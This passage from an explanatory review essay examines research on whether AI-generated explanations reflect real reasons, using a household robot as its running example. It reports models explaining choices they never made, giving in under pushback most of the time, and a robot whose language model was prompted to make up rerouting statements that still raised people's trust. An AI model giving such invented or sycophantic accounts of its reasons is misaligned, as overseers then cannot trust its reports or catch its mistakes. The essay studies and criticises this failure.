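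The version whose emails needed the least editing was also the worst of the three at identifying the preference behind them. That may be chance, since the results varied a lot across three runs, but fewer edits don't guarantee a better explanation. *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (2025) argues more generally that a measure based on edits is good only if it closely tracks the quality of the inferred preference.

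The preferences also describe style, which is only part of a reason. Gao and colleagues imagined a purpose for each one, such as introducing political news to children for the news summaries. By round 192, CIPHER had learned "simplified and playful storytelling language" for these summaries. That is accurate and enough to write the next summary, but a user writing for children would presumably also want the model to leave out gory details.

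A simulated user edits because of its assigned preference. People have other reasons, and Gröner and Chiou (2026) found that these matter in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*. They ran a simplified version of PRELUDE with GPT-4o as the user, and then with people who edited ten summaries for either children watching television or busy managers. One method kept a running list of preferences inferred from the edits. It was the only method whose summaries needed significantly less editing by the end, but only eight people had used it, and all of them seemed to have cut sentences with little rewriting. Gröner and Chiou suspect fatigue. A model could mistake a tired person's cuts for a preference for short summaries, which would fit the edits even if the person had no such preference.

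The inferred preferences contained little about which parts people had removed, or why. GPT-4o correctly noted that one user had "shortened the summary significantly", but it recorded no lengths, so later summaries didn't get shorter. The simulated users did not predict people's edits well. For the children's audience, GPT-4o's edited summaries averaged 157 tokens and people's averaged 88. There is reason for caution about the human results, because Gröner and Chiou kept only 30 of the 64 people who finished, excluding anyone who took less than five minutes or made no changes to the first summary.

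What people leave unchanged is also hard to interpret. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) simulates a "strong" user, who edits for every preference, and a "weak" user, who edits for only a few of them each time. A model that sees only the edits can't distinguish a weak user who didn't bother to fix the tone from one who liked it. A robot has the same problem when a parent stops the vacuum cleaner but ignores the mop. The parent may be fine with mopping or may not have objected yet, so in the example above, only explicit permission should count as evidence.

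### Reasons that people find appropriate

Researchers generated reasons for actions before large language models were common. In the late 2010s, Upol Ehsan and colleagues recorded people explaining their own moves in the video game Frogger, then trained a neural network to produce similar explanations from a game situation and a move. They called this rationalization, since the aim was to explain a program's move as if a person had made it. These explanations can help someone follow what the program is doing, but the network learned them from what players said, and the program may have chosen the move in an entirely different way.

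Language models can also explain people's actions in everyday life. *SocialGaze* (Vijjini, Menon and colleagues, 2024) gave several models about 1,500 stories from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and asked for a verdict and then a rationale. GPT-3.5 blamed the storyteller in 51% of cases, while the forum did so in 16%. GPT-3.5's figure fell to 24% when it first had to summarise the story and list what each side had done. Reviewers preferred the rationales from this version overall, but they rated the two versions as equally clear in every comparison and equally relevant to the verdict in 99%. Reviewers therefore could not have told from the clarity of the original rationales that the model was blaming people far too often.

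In *GPT-4 as a Moral Reasoner for Robot Command Rejection*, Wen, Ferraro and Matuszek (2024) more directly compared a model's reasons with people's. They wrote eight scenes in which someone asks a robot to do something wrong. In one, a friend asks the robot to order carrot cake for Robin, who hates carrot cake. GPT-4 ranked five replies: agreeing, refusing without a reason, and refusing with a reason based on the situation ("Robin hates carrot cake"), the robot's role (what a good friend would do), or both. It ranked a refusal first in every scene.

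A hundred people then each read one scene. They decided whether the robot should obey, chose the most important reason to give for refusing, and wrote their own reply. Only then did they rate GPT-4's preferred reply. The results were:

- 81 people thought that the robot should refuse.
- 36 chose the same reason as GPT-4, and 64 chose a different one. Picking one of the three reasons at random would have matched about 33.
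- 80 rated GPT-4's reply as appropriate or highly appropriate.

People's ratings did not seem to depend on whether GPT-4 had given their preferred reason, but they did depend on whether people agreed with the decision. The reply's average rating was 4.21 out of 5 among people who thought the robot should refuse and 3.37 among those who thought it should obey.

The figure of 64 out of 100 overstates the mismatch, because "both" overlaps with each of the other answers. There may also have been several good reasons for the same refusal. Wen and colleagues also suggest that the robot's answer may have persuaded people who weren't sure of their own. Whatever the cause, a high rating for appropriateness is very weak evidence that a model has found someone's actual reason. The same is true of finding GRACE's three explanations sensible. A parent who was thinking of the baby might still accept "you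 moved the vacuuming because guests drop crumbs", since it's a good reason.

### Explaining a choice that someone else made

A language model can also lose track of who made a choice. In psychology, choice blindness is people's failure to notice when someone swaps their choice for another. In the classic experiments, people picked the more attractive of two faces, and an experimenter secretly handed them the other one. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many then justified a choice they hadn't made.

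Wu tried this on 15 language models in *Aligning to Illusions* (March 2026). Each model read 200 pairs of chatbot responses, chose the better response in each pair and explained why. The experimenter then replied as if the model had chosen the other response. If it had chosen B, the experimenter said something like "Great, so you preferred Response A" and asked what made A stronger. The model's first answer was still in the conversation, so it could check which response it had chosen.

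Nine models accepted the false statement in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0% of cases. In one case, DeepSeek-V3 had called response A "unhelpful and repetitive" and chosen B for steering towards a solution. When told that it had preferred A, it wrote that A stayed focused and that B went off on a confusing tangent.

Wu then repeated the test with models that had given only a letter, without any explanation. Four of the 15 accepted significantly more false statements, while most of the models were about as reliable as before. DeepSeek-R1 changed the most, with its acceptance rate rising from 1.5% to 51.7%, and the paper's headline figure of "over 50%" comes from this model alone. Six models caught nearly every swap with or without an explanation, and one did better without it.

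Noticing a false statement didn't mean that a model would stand by its choice. In another condition, the experimenter described the choice correctly but said that the other response was much better and asked the model to reconsider. The median model gave in 91.4% of the time. (This figure covers 13 models, because a coding error spoiled the condition for two.)

People did worse than most models at spotting swaps, though their test was harder. Fifty people each judged 20 pairs. For four of these pairs, the page that asked for their reasons showed the response they had rejected, and they couldn't look back at the original pair. They reported 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%. One person had chosen an accurate explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the other response, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, the person praised it as "specific and accurate".

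The remaining 91% probably overstates how many people were fooled, since 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, and paid workers may not bother to object. Participants were also making quick judgements about unfamiliar text, whereas a parent is far less likely to forget why the vacuum cleaner had to stop while the baby is still asleep. But the assumption that the parent's answer is right 95% of the time looks optimistic if the robot asks three weeks later why the parent moved the vacuuming that Saturday.

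In Wu's experiment, the models had made a choice that contradicted the experimenter. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, tested what happens when there is no earlier choice to find. The study appeared in September 2026 and used two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. It works like this:

1. The model sees ten numbered options. The instruction is to choose one secretly and answer only "DONE".
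2. The experimenter's software writes "DONE" itself. Every run now has exactly the same text, so the model is in exactly the same state each time, and it can't be holding a different secret choice in each run.
3. The software asks which option the model chose. The answers spread over all ten options.
4. In other runs, the prompt states the choice, for example that it is number 8. The model then gives number 8 about 99.9% of the probability.
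5. In a third version, the software lets the model pick an answer at random and adds that answer to the conversation. When asked again, the model sticks to it in about 99% of cases.

Shkolnikov also asked the models why they had chosen their option and required answers to begin "I chose index N because". The models defended whichever choice was already in the conversation. When the prompt also contained a reason for the choice (that 8 is an even number), they gave that reason. Shkolnikov reports no percentage for the explanations, so the 99% applies only to the choice. The software scored each explanation by the option it named, so the scores don't show how much the reasons varied from run to run.

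This result agrees with Wu's. Most models reject a false claim about their choice if the conversation contradicts it, but otherwise explain whatever choice the conversation contains. Shkolnikov points out that an explanation written after the choice is already in the conversation may be a rationale invented afterward rather than a report of what caused the choice.

A household planner could confuse its own choices with the parent's in this way. Suppose the parent moves the vacuuming in the app, and the robot's log records only "18:30, vacuum the living room". When the grandparent asks why the robot chose that time, nothing in the log shows the model that the parent chose it. The model may well reply that evenings are better for vacuuming. If the log also records that the parent set the time, the model can at least attribute the choice correctly. If the parent gave a reason, the log should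 keep it in the parent's own words, because Shkolnikov's models repeated a recorded reason when they had one. If the parent gave none, the log should record that, and label any reason the model proposes as a guess that the parent can correct.

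## Whether generated explanations are accurate and useful

A log can record that the parent moved the vacuuming and what the parent said about it. When the planner chooses the time itself, the only account of its reason is the one that the model generates. Suppose the robot stays in its dock at one o'clock and tells the grandparent, "I'm waiting because the baby is asleep." There are three separate things to test about this explanation:

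- whether the sleeping baby is what led the planner to wait
- whether the grandparent can now predict what the robot will do in other situations, such as when someone asks it to make a smoothie
- whether the grandparent makes better decisions about when to overrule the robot

An explanation can be faithful, help people predict a robot's actions, or help them decide whether to intervene, without doing all three. Suppose a robot's planner never schedules vacuuming before two on Saturdays, and the explanation it generates is that the baby is asleep. If the real cause is a pattern in the planner's training text, the explanation is unfaithful, but it still predicts every Saturday correctly if the baby always sleeps until two. A printout of every number in the network would be faithful but wouldn't help anyone predict what the robot will do. An explanation may also let a grandparent predict with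 certainty that the robot will vacuum at one, but not help them decide whether to stop it.

### Changing the stated reason

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, look at faithfulness in models that drive cars. These models write out some reasoning before they predict a path. Foutter and colleagues call the reasoning functional if it improves the driving, which it can do without being faithful. The models they train produce four things in order:

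1. a description of the scene, for example that a fallen tree blocks the lane and the next lane is clear
2. a justification for what the car should do about it
3. a manoeuvre from a fixed list, such as "lane change left"
4. a path of 24 points covering the next six seconds

The intervention test is to overwrite one of the written steps and let the model carry on from there. If someone replaces "lane keeping" with "turn right", the path has to turn right. The model passes if, for any replacement text $r$,

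$$P(\text{path} \mid \text{image, earlier steps, } r) = \sum_{m} P(m \mid r)\,P(\text{path} \mid m)$$

where $m$ runs over the manoeuvres that the model might go on to write. (If the manoeuvre is the step that someone overwrote, $m$ is simply $r$.) The image doesn't appear on the right-hand side. Once someone has overwritten a step, only the new text and whatever the model writes after it may affect the path.

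To run this test on the household planner, someone would replace "the baby is asleep" with "nobody is asleep" in the planner's reasoning and leave the description of the home unchanged. If the planner then starts vacuuming, its decision depended on the stated reason. If it still waits, something else led it to wait. However, a planner that rereads the description, finds that the baby is asleep and keeps waiting would fail the test, even though most parents would much prefer it. A planner that is perfectly faithful in this sense would vacuum and wake the baby because of a single wrong sentence in its reasoning.

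Foutter and colleagues define the intervention test but don't evaluate their models with it, and they consider it generally impractical as a training target. Zhang and colleagues ran a similar test on RoboThink. When they gave its controller the opposite feedback, the controller reversed its adjustment. But the feedback came from a separate model, so the result doesn't show whether a model follows reasons it wrote itself.

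### Checking whether the steps agree

A weaker test leaves the text as it is and checks whether the steps fit together. Foutter and colleagues compare five pairs: the image with the description, the description with the justification, the justification with the manoeuvre, the manoeuvre with the path, and the justification with the path. Each pair $(u,v)$ gets $R(u,v) = 1$ if the two are consistent and 0 if they aren't, and the score for the whole is the product

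$$\mathcal{F} = \prod_{(u,v)} R(u,v)$$

so one contradiction is enough to make it zero. If a model writes that it is slowing down for a cyclist and then predicts a path that speeds up, the last pair fails, and nobody has to look inside the network to see that something is wrong.

Foutter and colleagues prove that consistency is necessary for faithfulness as they define it. If each step comes only from the one before, a path that contradicts the justification can't have come from it. But consistency isn't sufficient, because a model can choose the path directly from the image and also write a justification that matches it. For example, a planner that never vacuums before two on Saturdays and always gives the nap as the reason is consistent, even if the nap had no effect on its choice.

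Even the "necessary" half holds only if a faithful model also reasons correctly at every step. Suppose the planner misreads the baby monitor, writes "nobody is asleep" and starts vacuuming for that reason. This explanation is faithful, and it's useful to the parent, who can see at once what went wrong. But it would fail the comparison between the scene and the description. A low consistency score can therefore come from poor perception as well as from made-up reasons.

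### Better driving without better reasons

Before training anything, Foutter and colleagues checked whether reasoning and driving improve together in Alpamayo, a family of driving models from NVIDIA. They compared a version trained on annotated demonstrations with a later version also trained with reinforcement learning. For 200 samples, an annotator compared the image with each version's written reasoning, and judged whether the two pieces of reasoning differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. Foutter and colleagues separately measured which version's path was closer to the real one, both sideways and along the road.

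The later version's sideways error fell most reliably where its reasoning was also better. But its paths also improved in cases where both versions' reasoning was equally poor, and in some where the earlier version's reasoning was better. When the two versions' reasoning was similar, error along the road fell by about the same amount whether or not that reasoning fitted the scene. Foutter and colleagues call the link between reasoning and driving inconclusive.

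That word seems right, and the comparison doesn't support a stronger one. The 200 samples fall into six categories, so some of the groups are small. More importantly, a model could drive better with the same reasoning because it got better at turning "change to the left lane" into an accurate path, and the reasoning would still determine the movement. The comparison gives a reason to doubt that the written steps produce the path, but only overwriting the steps would show whether they do.

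### Training a model to be consistent

Foutter and colleagues then trained a driving model to write more consistent reasoning, using a critic called Pinocchio:

1. They collected 40,000 records of an image, reasoning and a path. A quarter were annotations by Gemini 3.1 Pro, a quarter came from a driving model, and the rest had contradictions that Foutter and colleagues introduced on purpose, either by swapping parts or with a language model.
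2. Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled each of the five pairs in each record as consistent or inconsistent.
3. They trained a much smaller model, Qwen3-VL-4B, to reproduce these labels. This is Pinocchio. On 250 new records, its balanced accuracy was 0.87 overall, ranging from 0.78 for the description and justification to 0.94 for the justification and manoeuvre.
4. They trained the driving model by reinforcement learning, with rewards for a path close to the real one, for pairs that Pinocchio rates as consistent, and for the right format.

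The consistency reward is the sum of the logarithms of Pinocchio's five probabilities. If all five are 0.9, the reward is $5 \ln 0.9 = -0.53$. If one drops to 0.1, the reward is $4 \ln 0.9 + \ln 0.1 = -2.72$. One obvious contradiction therefore lowers the reward a lot, and the model learns which pair caused the problem more easily than it would from a single score for the whole text.

The table shows the results on about 20,000 scenes from Germany, after training on scenes from the United States. Path error is the average distance from the path the car actually took, so lower is better.

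| Reinforcement learning rewards | Path error | All five pairs consistent | Path fits the justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.12 | 27.7% | 43.2% |
| Accurate path only | 4.17 | 43.4% | 59.1% |
| Reasoning that a model judges to match the expert's | 4.28 | 57.5% | 64.8% |
| Accurate path and Pinocchio | 4.32 | 61.4% | 71.1% |

Foutter and colleagues report these as improvements in faithfulness of 4% and 18%, which are the differences in percentage points between 61.4 and the two figures above it. They measured consistency, which is a weaker property than faithfulness. On scenes from the United States, the lead over the next-best method was only 2.4 points. Pinocchio mainly improved the match between the path and the text. The method that compared reasoning with an expert's did better on the match between the description and the image, at 76.9% against 69.2%, probably because Pinocchio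 is less accurate on that pair.

Rewarding only an accurate path also raised consistency by almost 16 points, so reasoning and driving improved together here, at least on average. Another method tested the reasoning with counterfactual swaps during training, which made it the closest to the intervention test. It reached 43.9%, about the same as rewarding the path alone.

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored all of this. It had also labelled Pinocchio's training data and written the reasoning that the driving model learned from, so some of the gain may come from learning to produce what Gemini accepts. Foutter and colleagues checked Gemini against four people on 100 records. It agreed with the majority on 87% to 95% of them, depending on the pair, and on four of the five pairs it agreed with individual people about as well as they agreed with each other. But those records came from the dataset used to train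 Pinocchio, before any model had learned to produce what Gemini accepts. Having people score the final model's output would be more convincing.

The evidence for the claim about rare situations is weaker. Gemini added hazards such as fires, falling cyclists and oncoming cars to 66 German scenes and judged whether each model's reasoning and path responded to them. The model trained with Pinocchio responded properly in both its reasoning and its path, and for the right reason, in 7.6% of scenes, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo. The reported 1.6-fold improvement amounts to about five scenes against three.

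Counting the two responses separately is more informative. For the Pinocchio model, the reasoning responded to the hazard in 12 scenes and the path responded in 21. If the two were unrelated, they would still coincide in about four scenes by chance, so the observed five is hardly evidence that one produced the other. The judge also required the model to attribute its movement to the hazard, so the raw overlap may have been larger. The test also changes the image and not the reasoning, so the text and the path could each respond to a cyclist independently.

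It did catch some plain contradictions. When a cyclist fell into the road, the model trained only for accurate paths wrote that it should slow down but then sped up. Alpamayo wrote that it would yield, but steered without braking. The model trained with Pinocchio wrote that it would brake and did. None of these models was controlling a car, so the results don't show how small errors would build up over a real drive.

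### Predicting what a model will answer

The grandparent can't overwrite the planner's reasoning and may not care how the network works. They care more about whether the explanation helps them predict the robot. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested this with yes/no questions that require some background knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. Participants saw a question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question. They then guessed GPT-4's answer to the follow-up and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. In a later phase, they also saw GPT-4's explanation of its first answer. They were told to guess the model's answer even if they thought it was wrong.

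The participants were 28 volunteers, all of them students, and most used language models often. There were 50 starting questions, each with seven kinds of follow-up:

| Change in the follow-up question | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A word such as "all" becomes "some" | 82% | 84% |
| A synonym or broader term replaces the key term | 76% | 80% |
| The question includes supporting facts | 76% | 82% |
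| The question reverses an assumption | 36% | 40% |
| A language model writes a new question (average of three models) | 53% | 53% |
| All kinds | 61.4% | 63.4% |

Accuracy was two percentage points higher with explanations. The figures cover 100 questions of each kind, or 700 in all, so the margin of error would be about five points if the guesses were independent, and the improvement could easily be chance. People also became much more confident in their guesses, with average confidence rising from 3.21 to 4.38. Practice might explain some of this increase, since the explanations came in the second phase, but practice should have improved accuracy too.

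The kind of follow-up question affected people's predictions far more than the explanation did. When the question reversed an assumption, such as by asking whether Mount Fuji would stick out of the sea if sea level were 4,000 metres higher, people predicted worse than chance, with or without an explanation. Predictions would be most useful in these cases, because something has changed and the old answer may no longer apply.

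Hong and Roth also had two language models do the guessing, and the models' results look much better than people's. With explanations, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose by about 30 points on average and GPT-4.1's by about 15. But the models, unlike the people, could say that they were unable to guess, which counted as a wrong answer, and most of the gain came from guessing more often. In one typical case, GPT-3.5 attempted 57% of the questions without an explanation and 91% with one. Its overall accuracy rose from 48% to 81%, but its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose only from 84% to 88%. The models' guesses also matched people's only about 60% of the time, so the models are a poor substitute for human participants.

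For the model judges, explanations that GPT-4 and two other models wrote after answering were slightly more useful than step-by-step reasoning written beforehand. An explanation written after the answer can't have produced it, so this result illustrates well how an explanation can help with prediction without being faithful. Hong and Roth are careful not to claim that the explanations were faithful.

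Hong and Roth also read what participants wrote about their guesses. Explanations helped when they contained a rule that the model later applied. One explanation mentioned a programme that gives free or cheap school lunches to eligible students, and a participant used this to work out how the model would answer a question about how many students are guaranteed lunch. When the follow-up changed a condition that the explanation hadn't covered, people had to guess. Some explanations misled people. One compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant concluded that the model would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth list this among the cases where a persuasive detail led someone to change a correct guess to a wrong one.

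By this standard, "I'm waiting because the baby is asleep" is a useful explanation for the robot to give the grandparent if the planner really does apply that rule to other tasks, because the grandparent can then predict what the robot will do with the blender. "Evenings are better for vacuuming" helps the grandparent predict the next vacuuming just as well, but it doesn't help with the blender.

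### Trust and better decisions

If people become more confident without becoming more accurate, explanations could make their decisions worse. Suppose the grandparent reviews 100 of the robot's plans, of which 80 are fine and 20 would wake the baby. A needless stop costs 1 and a woken baby costs 10. The following numbers are invented:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Good plans approved, out of 80 | 64 | 76 |
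| Bad plans stopped, out of 20 | 10 | 4 |
| Right decisions, out of 100 | 74 | 80 |
| Total cost | 116 | 164 |

The explanations make the grandparent trust the robot more. Since most plans are good, this raises the number of right decisions, and the grandparent would probably also report being happier with the robot in a survey. But the grandparent now catches 4 bad plans instead of 10, and the household is worse off. To tell whether explanations improve decisions, a study has to include some wrong plans and count how many of them people stop. Asking people whether they trust the robot isn't enough, because trusting a wrong plan is a failure.

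*Trust Through Transparency* (Sotomi, Kodi and Arab, 2025) surveyed people's trust in a robot that explains its decisions. The robot drives through a hallway and a workshop, and speaks when it detects that it might disturb people. Thirty students and staff watched it and answered the survey. 73.3% agreed that the explanations helped them understand the robot's decisions, and 70% felt more in control. 66.7% said the explanations increased their trust, while 16.7% said they didn't.

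How the robot produces those explanations makes the result rather worrying:

1. One model writes a caption for the camera image.
2. Another program makes a heat map of the parts of the image that mattered to an image-recognition network.
3. GPT-3.5 Turbo receives the caption and a summary of the heat map. Its prompt tells it to describe the view in one sentence and end with "a random suitable rerouting phrase".

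The prompt contains nothing about the navigation software's planned path. The first half of the sentence may correctly describe what is in front of the robot, but the part about where the robot is going is made up. Two thirds of the participants still said that explanations of this kind raised their trust.

Sotomi and colleagues didn't test whether people relied on the robot more or noticed its mistakes, so their results don't show that anyone trusted a wrong plan. They compared the system's output with correct labels on 196 images, and 35 of the outputs were wrong. If they had surveyed people separately about right and wrong explanations, they could have seen whether people trusted the robot less after wrong ones. The explanations appeared about 20 seconds on average after the software started, and an autonomous run took about 23 seconds, so a person deciding whether to step in front of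 the robot would often have decided before seeing one.

The studies of refused commands and choice blindness also suggest that people judge an explanation by how sensible it sounds. A grandparent who hears a good reason for vacuuming at one o'clock is therefore unlikely to get up and check the nursery.

### Answering from a record

One remedy is to have the model base its explanations on a record of what the robot did instead of on whatever sounds likely. What the record should contain depends on what people want to know. For *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) showed 100 people short videos and descriptions of robots doing housework, and collected 1,893 questions that these people would want to ask the robot.

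Only 9.8% of the questions were why-questions, although one of the two prompts called for questions that would require the robot to explain itself. The largest group, at 21.4%, was about details of what the robot had done, such as whether it had switched off the washing machine. People also rated why-questions as the second least important of the 12 categories. The most important were about what the robot would do if something went wrong and how it made sure it was doing its job correctly.

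These kinds of question need different tests. Someone can check whether the robot switched off the washing machine by reading a log or looking at the machine. The answer to "What will you do if the baby wakes up early?" is a prediction of the robot's own behaviour, so someone could test it by simulating an early waking. Only the why-questions need a test of faithfulness, and a log helps with those only as far as it records how the planner decided. Wachowiak and colleagues warn that a language model without access to the right records may invent an answer. They collected questions but didn't test how well any robot answered them.

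Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues (2026), in *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models*, use a stricter kind of record called an ontology. This is a formal vocabulary of things and the relations between them, to which a program can apply logical rules. Their robot inspects computer parts together with a person, and explains how one run of the task differed from another:

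1. For each run, a program records the number of steps, the time taken and how often the robot was unsure and left a part for the person to check.
2. It finds the normal range for each of these by taking the shortest interval that contains at least 68% of the runs. With 18 runs, that means the 13 values that lie closest together.
3. Logical rules derive comparisons, such as that one run was faster than another. A run counts as typical only if all three of its values are in the normal range.
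4. Another program strings the relevant facts together into a correct but almost unreadable text.
5. A language model, gpt-oss:20b, rewrites the text to be shorter and simpler.

A household robot could use the same method to tell the parent that vacuuming at one o'clock was unusual and took ten minutes longer than normal. Those facts wouldn't explain why the planner chose that time, since they describe what happened, not how the planner decided.

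Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues compared all 153 pairs of the 18 runs, which they recorded with a single person. The rewritten explanations were 33% to 93% shorter, depending on the level of detail. At the most detailed level, the average length fell from 1,789 words to 132, or from about 12 minutes of listening to under one. The explanations at the two more detailed levels also scored as easier to read on a standard readability formula. Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues did not test the explanations with users, and acknowledge that a user study would give a fuller picture.

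Their evidence that the rewriting keeps the meaning is weak. They compare how often each word occurs in the original and rewritten texts, leaving out very common words, and found an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.87. But "Plan X is cheaper than Plan Y" and "Plan Y is cheaper than Plan X" contain the same words, so this measure gives them a perfect similarity of 1. The logical rules guarantee that the facts are right only until the language model rewrites them. A program could fairly easily check each number and comparison in the final text against the stored facts, and reject any text that got one wrong.

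Grounded explanations can also become tedious if the robot repeats everything each time. Gebellí, Garrell and colleagues (2025), in *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions*, have the robot keep a list of what each person already knows about it. After every explanation, a language model adds the new points to the list. When the person asks something else, the robot looks up related points and estimates the probability that the person still remembers each one as

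$$P = e^{-\lambda t}$$

where $t$ is the time since the robot last explained it and $\lambda$ sets how fast the person forgets. With $\lambda = 0.1$ per week, the probability is 0.90 after one week and 0.67 after four. The more the person probably remembers, the shorter the explanation.

Gebellí and colleagues tested three versions with simulated conversations for a kitchen robot and a hospital robot, again without any users. The best version writes a full explanation from the log, then shortens it. It left out detail only when the simulated person already knew something relevant. All three versions rely on the log containing the real cause of the robot's actions.

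That assumption matters more when the robot remembers its explanations. If the robot told the grandparent that it vacuums in the evening because evenings are better, it will list this as something the grandparent knows. A week later, the robot may leave the reason out or refer back to it, and the grandparent gets no second chance to notice that the reason was wrong. When the parent corrects an explanation, the robot should remove the false point from everyone's list and tell the people who heard it.
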